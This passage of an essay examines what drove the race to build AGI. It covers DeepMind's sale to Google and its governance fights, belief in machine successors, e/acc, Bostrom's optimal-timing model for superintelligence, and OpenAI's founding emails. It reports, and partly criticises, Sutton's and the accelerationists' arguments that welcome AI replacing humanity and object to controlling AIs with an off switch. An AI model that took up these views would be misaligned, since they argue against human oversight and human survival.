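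Hassabis rejected bids from Facebook and from Musk, whose fear of DeepMind later helped bring about OpenAI. According to LessWrong's review, Facebook offered more than Google. Turning down a higher price is evidence about the founders' motives, and it counts against the idea that they simply sold to the highest bidder. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how much they gave up. Google's computing power was also valuable to them, and Hodson estimates that Hassabis's own stock was still worth around £100 million.

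The founders also asked for conditions, and by their account, Google agreed that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Hodson revealed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which lawyers drew up in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Neither company publicly named the board's members, but one of Hodson's sources said that all three founders were on it.

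Founders who only wanted a good price would probably not have spent months negotiating over a technology that didn't exist. The agreement makes sense if they believed that they should largely control AGI themselves. Their reason may have been safety, since Legg had argued in 2009 that safety work had to happen close to the winning team, and a board that included the founders would keep them close. Such a board would also have suited people who simply liked being in charge.

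The deal can also be read as an ordinary commercial takeover, with all this incidental to it. Payne described it as "in large part" an acquisition of talent, and Google's chief executive, Larry Page, led it himself. AI Book Review's piece on *The Infinity Machine* places DeepMind in a long line of British technology companies, such as the chip designer ARM and the software company Autonomy, that sold themselves to foreign buyers for capital and expertise. Founders of such companies often ask for independence and often become rich.

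The commercial reading explains Google's side fairly well. In 2017 DeepMind lost £282 million, roughly three quarters of the purchase price Hodson gives, at the 2014 exchange rate, and earned only £54 million from other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A buyer looking for quick returns would have closed it. But its successes, above all its program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over a Go champion, were excellent publicity, and Hodson notes that it was better for Google to employ these researchers than to lose them to Facebook or Apple. Page's enthusiasm for AI probably helped too. But the commercial reading starts in 2014, when there was a company to buy, so it explains little about why the founders had spent the previous three years building one.

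### The attempt to win independence

The Ethics Board's authority began with AGI, and Google's commercial interest began long before that. DeepMind's health division showed what could happen in between. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google absorbed the division, and its partner hospitals got three days' notice. (DeepMind said that no contracts would move without the hospitals' consent.)

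The founders had meanwhile sought a more independent legal structure for the whole company. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had proposed a partial spin-out and, among other options, a legal form that non-profit groups use. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

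The non-profit proposal is better evidence of the founders' motives than the spin-out proposal. A spin-out could have made them richer, because they might have owned shares in a company that was by then famous. A non-profit would have made that much harder, so asking for one suggests that they cared about control for some reason other than its market value. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Hassabis also secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind to beat Jim Simons, the mathematician behind one of the most successful trading firms in history. Hassabis may have wanted the profit, but he may also have enjoyed the prospect of beating Simons for its own sake, and a lab with its own income would have needed Google less.

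Alphabet could refuse because it paid for everything. If the founders had resigned, they could not have taken the computers with them. By selling the company to get the means of building AGI, they had lost most of their power to decide how to govern it.

### ChatGPT and the merger

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business (Nolan, 2026). Hassabis took the release more personally. "This is war," he told Mallaby, according to TBPN Digest. "They've parked the tanks in my front yard."

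In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that one focused team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Fortune, 2023). Hassabis used "strike teams", a method he had learned in the games industry, to move researchers from their own projects onto shared code with a defined goal. Within about two and a half years the lab's Gemini models were beating OpenAI's on benchmarks.

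The merger ended the campaign for independence, but it gave Hassabis command of nearly all of Google's AI research in a contest he badly wanted to win. Mallaby thinks he was too competitive to leave. Still, his motives were no longer needed to explain the pace, because a manager with no opinion about AGI but a search business to protect would also have merged the laboratories and told them to hurry.

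The old conditions held up less well. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 public pledge not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter of protest, and a group of London staff began trying to form a union. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the deal. Giving up a job in protest leaves little doubt about the motive, but it may not slow the lab down, since the people who stay carry on the work.

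### Hassabis on slowing down

By the summer of 2026 Hassabis was asking for outside restraint. In July he proposed an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA, which polices Wall Street brokers (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. That month he also called for "urgent action" in the "precious window" before AGI (TechRadar, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*). In September he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that the details need refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

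On 5 August, Hassabis gave up running DeepMind and became its chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes the memos to staff. Hassabis wrote that he had been "working towards AGI my whole life" and wanted time to help get the next steps right. Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work". No one replaced Hassabis as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who promised "velocity", took over daily operations and reports to Pichai.

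The circumstances leave doubt about whether the resignation was a sacrifice for the sake of caution. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates, and one engineer told Nolan that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Three engineers said the change partly absorbed DeepMind into the rest of Google. Google denied this and called Hassabis's new role an expanded one.

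The calls for a slowdown have a similar problem, because Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, and a company that is behind has a commercial reason to want its rivals held up. Hassabis is unlikely to have invented his concern for the occasion, since he was already negotiating over the control of AGI in 2013. He proposed a referee with power over every lab, including his own, having already tried to put safeguards in a contract with Google, which paid for his computers.

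## Belief in machine successors and a transformed world

Larry Page, who led Google's purchase of DeepMind, reportedly did not mind the idea of machines replacing people one day. He argued about it with Elon Musk, then a close friend, and called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over future digital life forms. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told a court in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because of this insult.

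Accounts differ on when Musk and Page had the argument. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Business Insider (2023) relays a *New York Times* account that places it at his 44th birthday, in 2015, at a resort in Napa Valley. Musk also gave 2015 in his testimony. They may have had the argument more than once, since Fortune (2023) quotes Musk on late-night talks about AI safety at Page's house.

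The date affects how much the quarrel can explain. In the summer of 2013 Google had not yet bought DeepMind, so an argument then might help explain why Musk tried to buy the company himself. By the summer of 2015 Musk had been warning in public about superintelligence for months, so an argument then can't have started his fear and could at most have convinced him that the head of Google didn't share it.

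Musk also had a reason to tell the story in court, because he was suing OpenAI for betraying its mission and it helped him to say that he had founded it to protect humanity. But he had told much the same story in 2023, before he sued. The physicist Max Tegmark also wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that he had heard Page make the accusation at a party in Napa Valley. There is therefore fairly good evidence of Page's belief, though most of it comes from people who disagreed with him.

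### Three beliefs about the future

People who expect AI to transform the world may believe that machine successors would be good in themselves, that AGI will end death and scarcity for humans, or that AGI is inevitable. Many believe more than one of these, but each affects the speed of AI development differently. Someone who thinks successors are good in themselves has less reason to be careful, because they would mind less if humans lost control. Someone who expects AGI to end death has a reason to hurry, because more people die the longer it takes. And someone who thinks AGI is inevitable can conclude that holding back would achieve nothing.

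None of these beliefs gives anyone a reason to care who builds AGI first. A person dying of cancer does not mind which company cures it. Like curiosity, these beliefs lead to a race only when combined with something else, such as distrust of the other contestants.

### Welcoming machine successors

Richard Sutton, who won computer science's highest honour, the Turing Award, in 2025, is probably the most eminent scientist to welcome machine succession. In an interview that year with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that it is inevitable: no government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

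The last step is open to question. The physicists at Los Alamos were presumably cleverer than Truman, but he still decided whether they would build the hydrogen bomb. Sutton could answer that a superintelligence would be much further ahead of us than a physicist is ahead of a president. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen eventually, not that it would be good or that anyone should bring it forward.

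Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it. He sees designed intelligence as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and he thinks humanity's record is poor enough that we should be open to change. He compares AIs to children, whom a parent would not want to control with an off switch. When an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

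Patel objected that kinship is not enough, since Nazis were human too and we would not happily hand power to a generation of them merely because they were our descendants. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because most people have not agreed to a successor, and a developer who took that principle seriously would have to wait until they had.

Sutton's view has a small organised following. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella runs symposia on building a "worthy successor", an AI so wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. About 100 guests attended one in San Francisco in 2025, according to a *Wired* report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Sigal Samuel's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes another in New York, where one speaker wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella told him he was in "probably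 the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. Faggella's standard could even be a reason to delay, since a lab that wanted a worthy successor would first have to find out how to make one.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is more directly about speed. Its best-known advocate is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist formerly at Google who posted online as "Beff Jezos". *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in his newsletter in 2022, starts from a hypothesis in physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up more energy. On this view, life, intelligence and capitalism are successive ways of doing this. The movement's goal is to follow "the will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilisations. These need not be human, because the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

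One reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body would feed younger living things. The reader has a fair point that a tendency in nature is not a reason to help it along. It is also odd to campaign for an outcome that physics supposedly favours anyway.

The practical advice in the *Notes* is to leave new technology to the market and regulate it as little as possible. In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto with a similar message that named Beff Jezos a "patron saint", according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. Andreessen may well have been sincere, but a venture capitalist who cared only about returns would also have asked for less regulation.

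The movement's influence on policy is disputed. Metcalf (2025), in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, ties it closely to the Trump administration, while a 404 Media headline describes Trump as a disappointment to accelerationists. *The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026) reports that hardly anyone on Twitter or the popular technology podcasts mentions e/acc any more. The labs did not slow down as e/acc faded, so they evidently did not need the movement to sustain their pace.

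### Bostrom's argument about the cost of delay

The case for hurrying is much stronger if AGI would save people who are alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. If a six-week pause in AI development postponed a cure for ageing by six weeks, about 7 million people would die in the meantime.

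Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching now then gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

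(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised people's remaining years from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

A more realistic choice is how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r. People die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best waiting time in years is

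t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

and if this is zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Some of his results are below.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| **10%** | Launch at once | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
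| **50%** | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

In the row where the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk is down to about 19 per cent. Another year of research would then remove nearly 2 percentage points of risk. But each person also has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, and so of missing a launch that they would have had an 81 per cent chance of surviving, which is a loss of about 2 points as well. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the gain and loss balance at a risk of about 69 per cent, so under the model it is best to launch immediately at a 50 per cent risk of human extinction.

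The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If they care 3 per cent less about each successive year, the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety improves by 1 per cent a year, they should wait 29 years before launching. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should again launch at once.

Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than the table. He suggests moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers will learn most about safety once they have the real system to test. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

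In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this disclaimer too convenient. He objects that the model leaves out future generations, although many people alive today care about them. He also thinks most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. I think the point about future generations is his strongest objection. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so the model treats a 19 per cent chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 19 per cent of people, even though only the first could leave no future generations.

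Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* added that the choice of whom to count had predetermined the answer. Bostrom replied that he does not consider this way of counting the whole truth, but that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about people in other countries, let alone in future millennia. He also agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for AI. Such progress would weaken the argument for haste, which depends on AGI being the only way to save most of the people now alive.

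If a lab's leaders accepted Bostrom's model and put the risk at 5 per cent, they would usually not be in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, all the labs would prefer to slow down together, but these leaders would think a long slowdown would lead to millions more deaths. They would hurry even without rivals, so they would not want an enforceable agreement to slow down.

It is harder to show that anyone has acted on this reasoning. The paper appeared long after the main labs were under way, so it can't have led to their founding, though the much older hope of ending disease could have. Häggström worries that the paper will encourage Dario Amodei, who he thinks is driven more by glory and ambition than by money. His evidence is mostly the heroic tone of one of Amodei's essays. Later that year, however, Amodei delayed Anthropic's next model.

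### Belief that AGI is inevitable

Arguments about inevitability depend heavily on the word "eventually". Sutton says that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, which would be true even if it took them a century. The belief speeds up a race only when people move from "someone will build AGI one day" to "someone will build it soon whatever we do". The second claim is much harder to support, because the date depends on how much money and effort people put in.

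Tech Brew (2025) describes a survey in which AI researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour developing AI as quickly as possible. Overall, 29 per cent of the researchers favoured this and about four in ten opposed it. Belief in inevitability may have led some researchers to favour speed, or those who already wanted speed may have found inevitability comfortable to believe.

*The memetics of AI successionism* (2025) similarly suggests that belief in successors relieves the pain of thinking that your work might destroy humanity, because it makes humanity's replacement seem good or unavoidable. If so, the race may be as much a cause of these beliefs as a result of them.

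### Is belief in AGI a religion?

In 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party. At a leadership retreat, he burned a wooden effigy representing an AI at odds with human interests. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao describes a quasi-religious belief in AGI inside OpenAI and argues that the company's mission also helps it attract money and talent.

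Chants at an office party are weak evidence, since people at many companies do embarrassing things at parties. The effigy is more interesting because Sutskever was dramatising a danger as well as a hope. In November 2023 he joined the board members who dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so his fervour did not lead him to support whatever Altman wanted to do.

Others have drawn a broader comparison with religion, including *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 and Robert Wright in a 2026 book. In *The people who want AI to replace us*, Illing discusses how the hope for machine successors borrows old ideas of salvation and transcendence. This hope resembles religion in that both involve beliefs about the final fate of humanity, and in both a small group of people thinks it has a special part to play.

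But a resemblance to religion doesn't show that the belief is false. It may explain why people find the idea attractive, and it is a good reason to check their evidence carefully. Some of that evidence is now available. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5 per cent of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also released a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

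OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and an AI that falls short on more than half of freelance projects does not meet that definition. Still, critics who treated AGI as a fantasy were wrong about how far the technology would get. Their mistake does not prove the believers' other claims. Nobody has yet shown that AI can stop people ageing, and no benchmark could show that it would be good for machines to replace us.

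### The TESCREAL thesis

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace much of the drive to build AGI to a group of overlapping ideologies. The acronym stands for transhumanism, the aim of enhancing humans with technology; extropianism, an early, optimistic branch of transhumanism; singularitarianism, the expectation of runaway machine intelligence; cosmism, the hope of spreading intelligence through space; rationalism, an online movement for better reasoning; effective altruism, the effort to do the most good with limited resources; and longtermism, the view that the far future should be given great weight.

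Gebru and Torres argue that this framework has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps developers evade accountability while their systems centralise power and harm marginalised groups. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks and develop safety protocols for them, instead of trying to build a system that does everything.

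The historical link to eugenics is real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. But an idea's origins do little to explain why a particular person holds it now. Even Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which is sympathetic to the thesis, comes with a note that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. If so, the ideologies must affect them indirectly, for instance through the people who fund the labs and set their goals.

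DeepMind is a good example of how belief in a world transformed by AI can contribute to a race, since Hassabis went to the Singularity Summit to find his first major investor. Such belief explains that investment better than the profit motive does. For Google's merger of its laboratories in 2023, profit is the better explanation.

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* offers a rival explanation, calling effective altruism and e/acc a "thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. This explanation fits Andreessen's manifesto well enough, but it fits DeepMind's early investors much less well, because there was hardly any business for the philosophy to disguise.

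### Who holds these beliefs, and what did they change?

Most AI researchers do not seem devoted to AGI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a summer 2024 survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, while 11 per cent named malicious use. They also cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, in which 23 per cent prioritised pursuing AGI directly over designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit.

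We can learn little from these surveys about the people who decide how fast to develop AI. More than three quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and fewer than a tenth of the invited researchers started the questionnaire. A few dozen founders, executives and investors could set the pace of the race even if nearly everyone else in the field had other concerns. There is no comparable survey of this group, only interviews, essays and a few accounts of arguments at parties.

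Among the few people with that much power over a major lab, the hope that AGI will cure disease and create abundance is common. Hassabis and Amodei have both expressed it. Outright successionism is much rarer, and Page is the only one of them whom witnesses describe as holding it. Even in his case, no known decision clearly depended on that belief. He wanted Google to buy DeepMind, but Facebook wanted to buy it too, and nobody has suggested that Mark Zuckerberg was motivated by a belief in machine successors.

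Page's belief in machine successors may have affected the race more through Musk than through Google. Musk thought that Page, who headed the leading AI company, did not care enough whether humans survived, and he helped start a rival. If his account is even roughly right, Musk entered the race in reaction to a belief he hated.

The same traditions also produced the people who most want to stop the race. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes accelerationists and effective altruists as close in outlook, differing mainly in how dangerous they think AGI is. A person who expects a glorious future in space may want to get there sooner, or may be terrified of an accident on the way. Bostrom has made the case for both sides. In a 2003 paper that gave full weight to future generations, he argued that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile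 if they made extinction less likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come from the same circles, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which ran the Singularity Summit. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. According to Bostrom, they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses should help the planet get there safely. This plan is highly transhumanist, even though it would shut down every frontier AI lab in the world.

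## OpenAI's founding emails, 2015 to 2019

Musk's quarrel with Larry Page gave him a reason to want a rival to Google, but it was Sam Altman who proposed building one, in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. That email and dozens of others among OpenAI's founders are public because Musk later sued the company. (A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.)

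Musk and OpenAI selected much of the correspondence that became public. OpenAI (2024) published messages in a December post that make Musk look greedy for control, while Musk's lawyers filed messages that make his co-founders look greedy for money. This selection is quite helpful for studying motives, because each side looked for messages the other would rather have kept private. Passages that flatter Musk deserve more suspicion, since he was OpenAI's biggest donor and his co-founders needed to keep him happy.

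### Someone other than Google

Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would be paid like start-up employees if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

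Even if AI is inevitable, a second group should try to build it first only if Google would be a bad owner, the new group would be a better one, and its arrival would do more good than the extra hurry would do harm. Altman argued for none of these points, though Musk needed little persuading about the first. The released emails from 2015 don't discuss the extra hurry. Greg Brockman, the software engineer who was recruiting the team, came closest when he wrote that he hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning.

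In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The lab would aim to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". He proposed five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Altman was also working on a public letter calling for AI regulation, but he wanted to hold it until the lab was under way, when he thought more people would support it. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

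To keep one company from controlling AGI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk first discussed giving control to five wealthy people, including themselves. Regulation would have bound Google as well as their new lab, but they planned to wait until the lab was under way before calling for it.

By November the founders were planning to raise $100 million. Musk told Brockman they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. The $1 billion figure in OpenAI's founding announcement was therefore chosen partly for how it would look beside its rivals' budgets.

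Most of the pledged money never came. In a March post, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In court, Musk put his own contribution at $38 million (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). The investor Vinod Khosla says he came to invest because Musk balked at the pledge and insisted on control (Lazarus, 2026, *OpenAI's original VC bet*). But the plan had shrunk well before any quarrel. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises an email chain, starting in February 2016, in which Musk would give $20 million a year for three years, Altman $10 million a year and other donors $5 million a year. That comes to $105 million, about what the founders had meant to raise before Musk asked for a bigger number.

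This weakens the founding pledges as evidence for the belief account, because a pledge is only costly once the donor pays it. The profit account does not easily explain why Musk paid tens of millions of dollars with no prospect of a return, but it is consistent with the other $900 million or so going unpaid.

Musk explained privately that he was acting on his fears. He told Altman that November that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief", even if it took time away from SpaceX and Tesla. He wanted to call the lab "Freemind", to signal the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

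OpenAI was already competing for researchers when it launched on 11 December. That morning, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to "kill it". He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and Musk approved, as The Verge (2024) reported. Three days earlier, Musk had drafted a line for the announcement saying that the pay was low compared with what others would offer.

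Hassabis wrote to Musk three weeks later to object to OpenAI's plan to share its work. He called the approach "actually very dangerous" and linked to Scott Alexander's essay with the parable of the bomb-building instructions. Musk passed the email to Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to lead OpenAI's research. Sutskever answered that sharing everything was right for now, at least "for recruitment purposes", but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup."

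That is a reasonable answer to Alexander, since a lab can stop publishing instructions once they start to work. But openness was also supposed to distinguish OpenAI from Google. If OpenAI stopped sharing its science as it got close to AGI, it would be the one holding the technology, and the public would have to trust its founders as it would otherwise have had to trust Page and Hassabis.

### What the first researchers gave up

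In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what OpenAI was paying and what people could get elsewhere. Members of the founding team had accepted $175,000 a year plus stock in Y Combinator. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised their salaries to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore counteroffers. They could also swap the stock for a bonus of $125,000 a year. New recruits got $175,000 and a performance bonus of about $125,000.

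The table compares these packages with the outside figures Brockman gave. It counts the bonus in full and puts Ian Goodfellow on the founders' terms, as Brockman intended to do.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere | OpenAI package | Difference per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wojciech Zaremba** | $1.25 million (Facebook, verbal offer) | $400,000 | −$850,000 |
| **Andrew Tulloch** | $800,000 (Facebook, current pay) | $300,000 | −$500,000 |
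| **Ian Goodfellow** | $765,000 (Google, current pay) | $400,000 | −$365,000 |
| **John Schulman** | $250,000 (DeepMind, offer) | $400,000 | +$150,000 |

Zaremba's choice is strong evidence that he wanted something other than a salary, especially since he made it before the raise. Facebook's offer was not in writing, but even half of it would have been much more than OpenAI was paying. Schulman's choice is very little evidence of his motives, because DeepMind might have gone up to $300,000 and OpenAI still paid more than that after the raise. The two presumably joined for similar reasons, but the evidence is stronger for Zaremba because he turned down a better offer.

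Tulloch and Goodfellow had not yet joined. Tulloch was close to saying yes but worried about "such a large paycut". Goodfellow said money was not his main concern, though he wanted to be sure he could buy a house.

A pay cut also doesn't show which other motive was at work. Researchers may have taken one to keep AGI away from Google, or because they wanted to publish freely, work with Sutskever or be a founder of something. (It should be said that $300,000 is not a vow of poverty.)

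Brockman asked Musk whether they should hold firm with Tulloch and tell him to join only if he was excited enough to take the pay cut. That would have screened out people who were mainly there for the money. Musk replied, "Let's go higher," arguing that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a win for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news.

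This is good evidence that the fear was real, since people don't usually try to impress colleagues by telling them about their mental stress. Three days earlier he had put the chance of DeepMind succeeding within two or three years at more than 10 per cent. But fear of losing to DeepMind led him to drop a test that would have shown him who shared that fear. From then on, higher pay at OpenAI made a person's decision to work there weaker evidence that they shared it.

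Higher pay did not solve the problem either. In January 2018 Brockman reported that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay, and listed Goodfellow as working at Google.

### Sutskever's case for capital

Musk was the first of the founders to regret making OpenAI a non-profit. He wanted the profit motive for its effect on the staff, not for the returns. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that setting OpenAI up as a non-profit might have been the wrong move, because the "sense of urgency is not as high."

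Sutskever gave a different reason. In February 2016 he had told Musk that AI lacked ideas, and that big clusters of computers mattered less. By the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind. Extra chips had once mostly let a lab run more experiments of the same size, and a university could keep up. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, so a lab with a big cluster could run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time.

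On 12 July he set out the consequences in an email called "The business of building AGI". He argued that breakthroughs come from models that take seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were doing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. The hardware a lab can run for ten days therefore limits what it can discover. He expected hardware for neural networks to get ten times faster every year for four or five years. He thought that with enough of it, researchers would find the right algorithms, just as physicists would work out the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator. He also thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in all.

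OpenAI had 600 graphics chips. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 and Facebook's lab 15,000 to 20,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. They would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million a year to run.

He was too optimistic about dates (he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years), and he based his rule about seven to ten days on a short stretch of history. But he was right about the main point, that bigger experiments would produce much better AI. The email is also evidence about motive, because he wrote at length about spending capital and never mentioned anyone's return on it. The coordination account fits parts of the email well, because how large a cluster had to be to compete depended on what rivals had.

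It fits less well with another item on Sutskever's list, which was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition. OpenAI was founded so that nobody would have sole control of AGI, and seeking an exclusive advantage is consistent with that aim if you trust only yourself.

Nine days later Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI stay a non-profit through 2017, become a for-profit company making hardware as well as AI in 2018, and later become a government project, at a date he gave as "??".

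China was "another" reason for the change and can't have started it, because Musk had told Brockman eight days earlier that the non-profit might no longer be the right structure, and Brockman and Sutskever thought so too. It may have made everyone more comfortable with the change, though. The reasoning is also a little strange, because if China was going to take whatever OpenAI developed, developing it faster would give China more to take. Musk's worry was a better argument for tighter security than for a for-profit company.

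### The negotiation over control

On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event." All four leaders were already discussing a for-profit company, and they spent the next six weeks arguing about who would run it.

Brockman and Sutskever told Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's go-between, that they would give Musk more control only if he spent more time on the company. By her account, their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They would accept Musk's control for the first two or three years if it was certain to end. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to go and start a company.

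Musk also had money that OpenAI needed. That month Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, mentioned that he had held back the usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep holding it back. Altman later testified that this left OpenAI with very little cash, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, paid for salaries and operations in the meantime.

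The two sides got quite close to agreeing on ownership. Texts between Brockman and Zilis describe Musk as fairly immovable on having 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. Brockman and Sutskever proposed a draft that gave him 51.20 per cent, with 11.01 per cent each for themselves and Altman.

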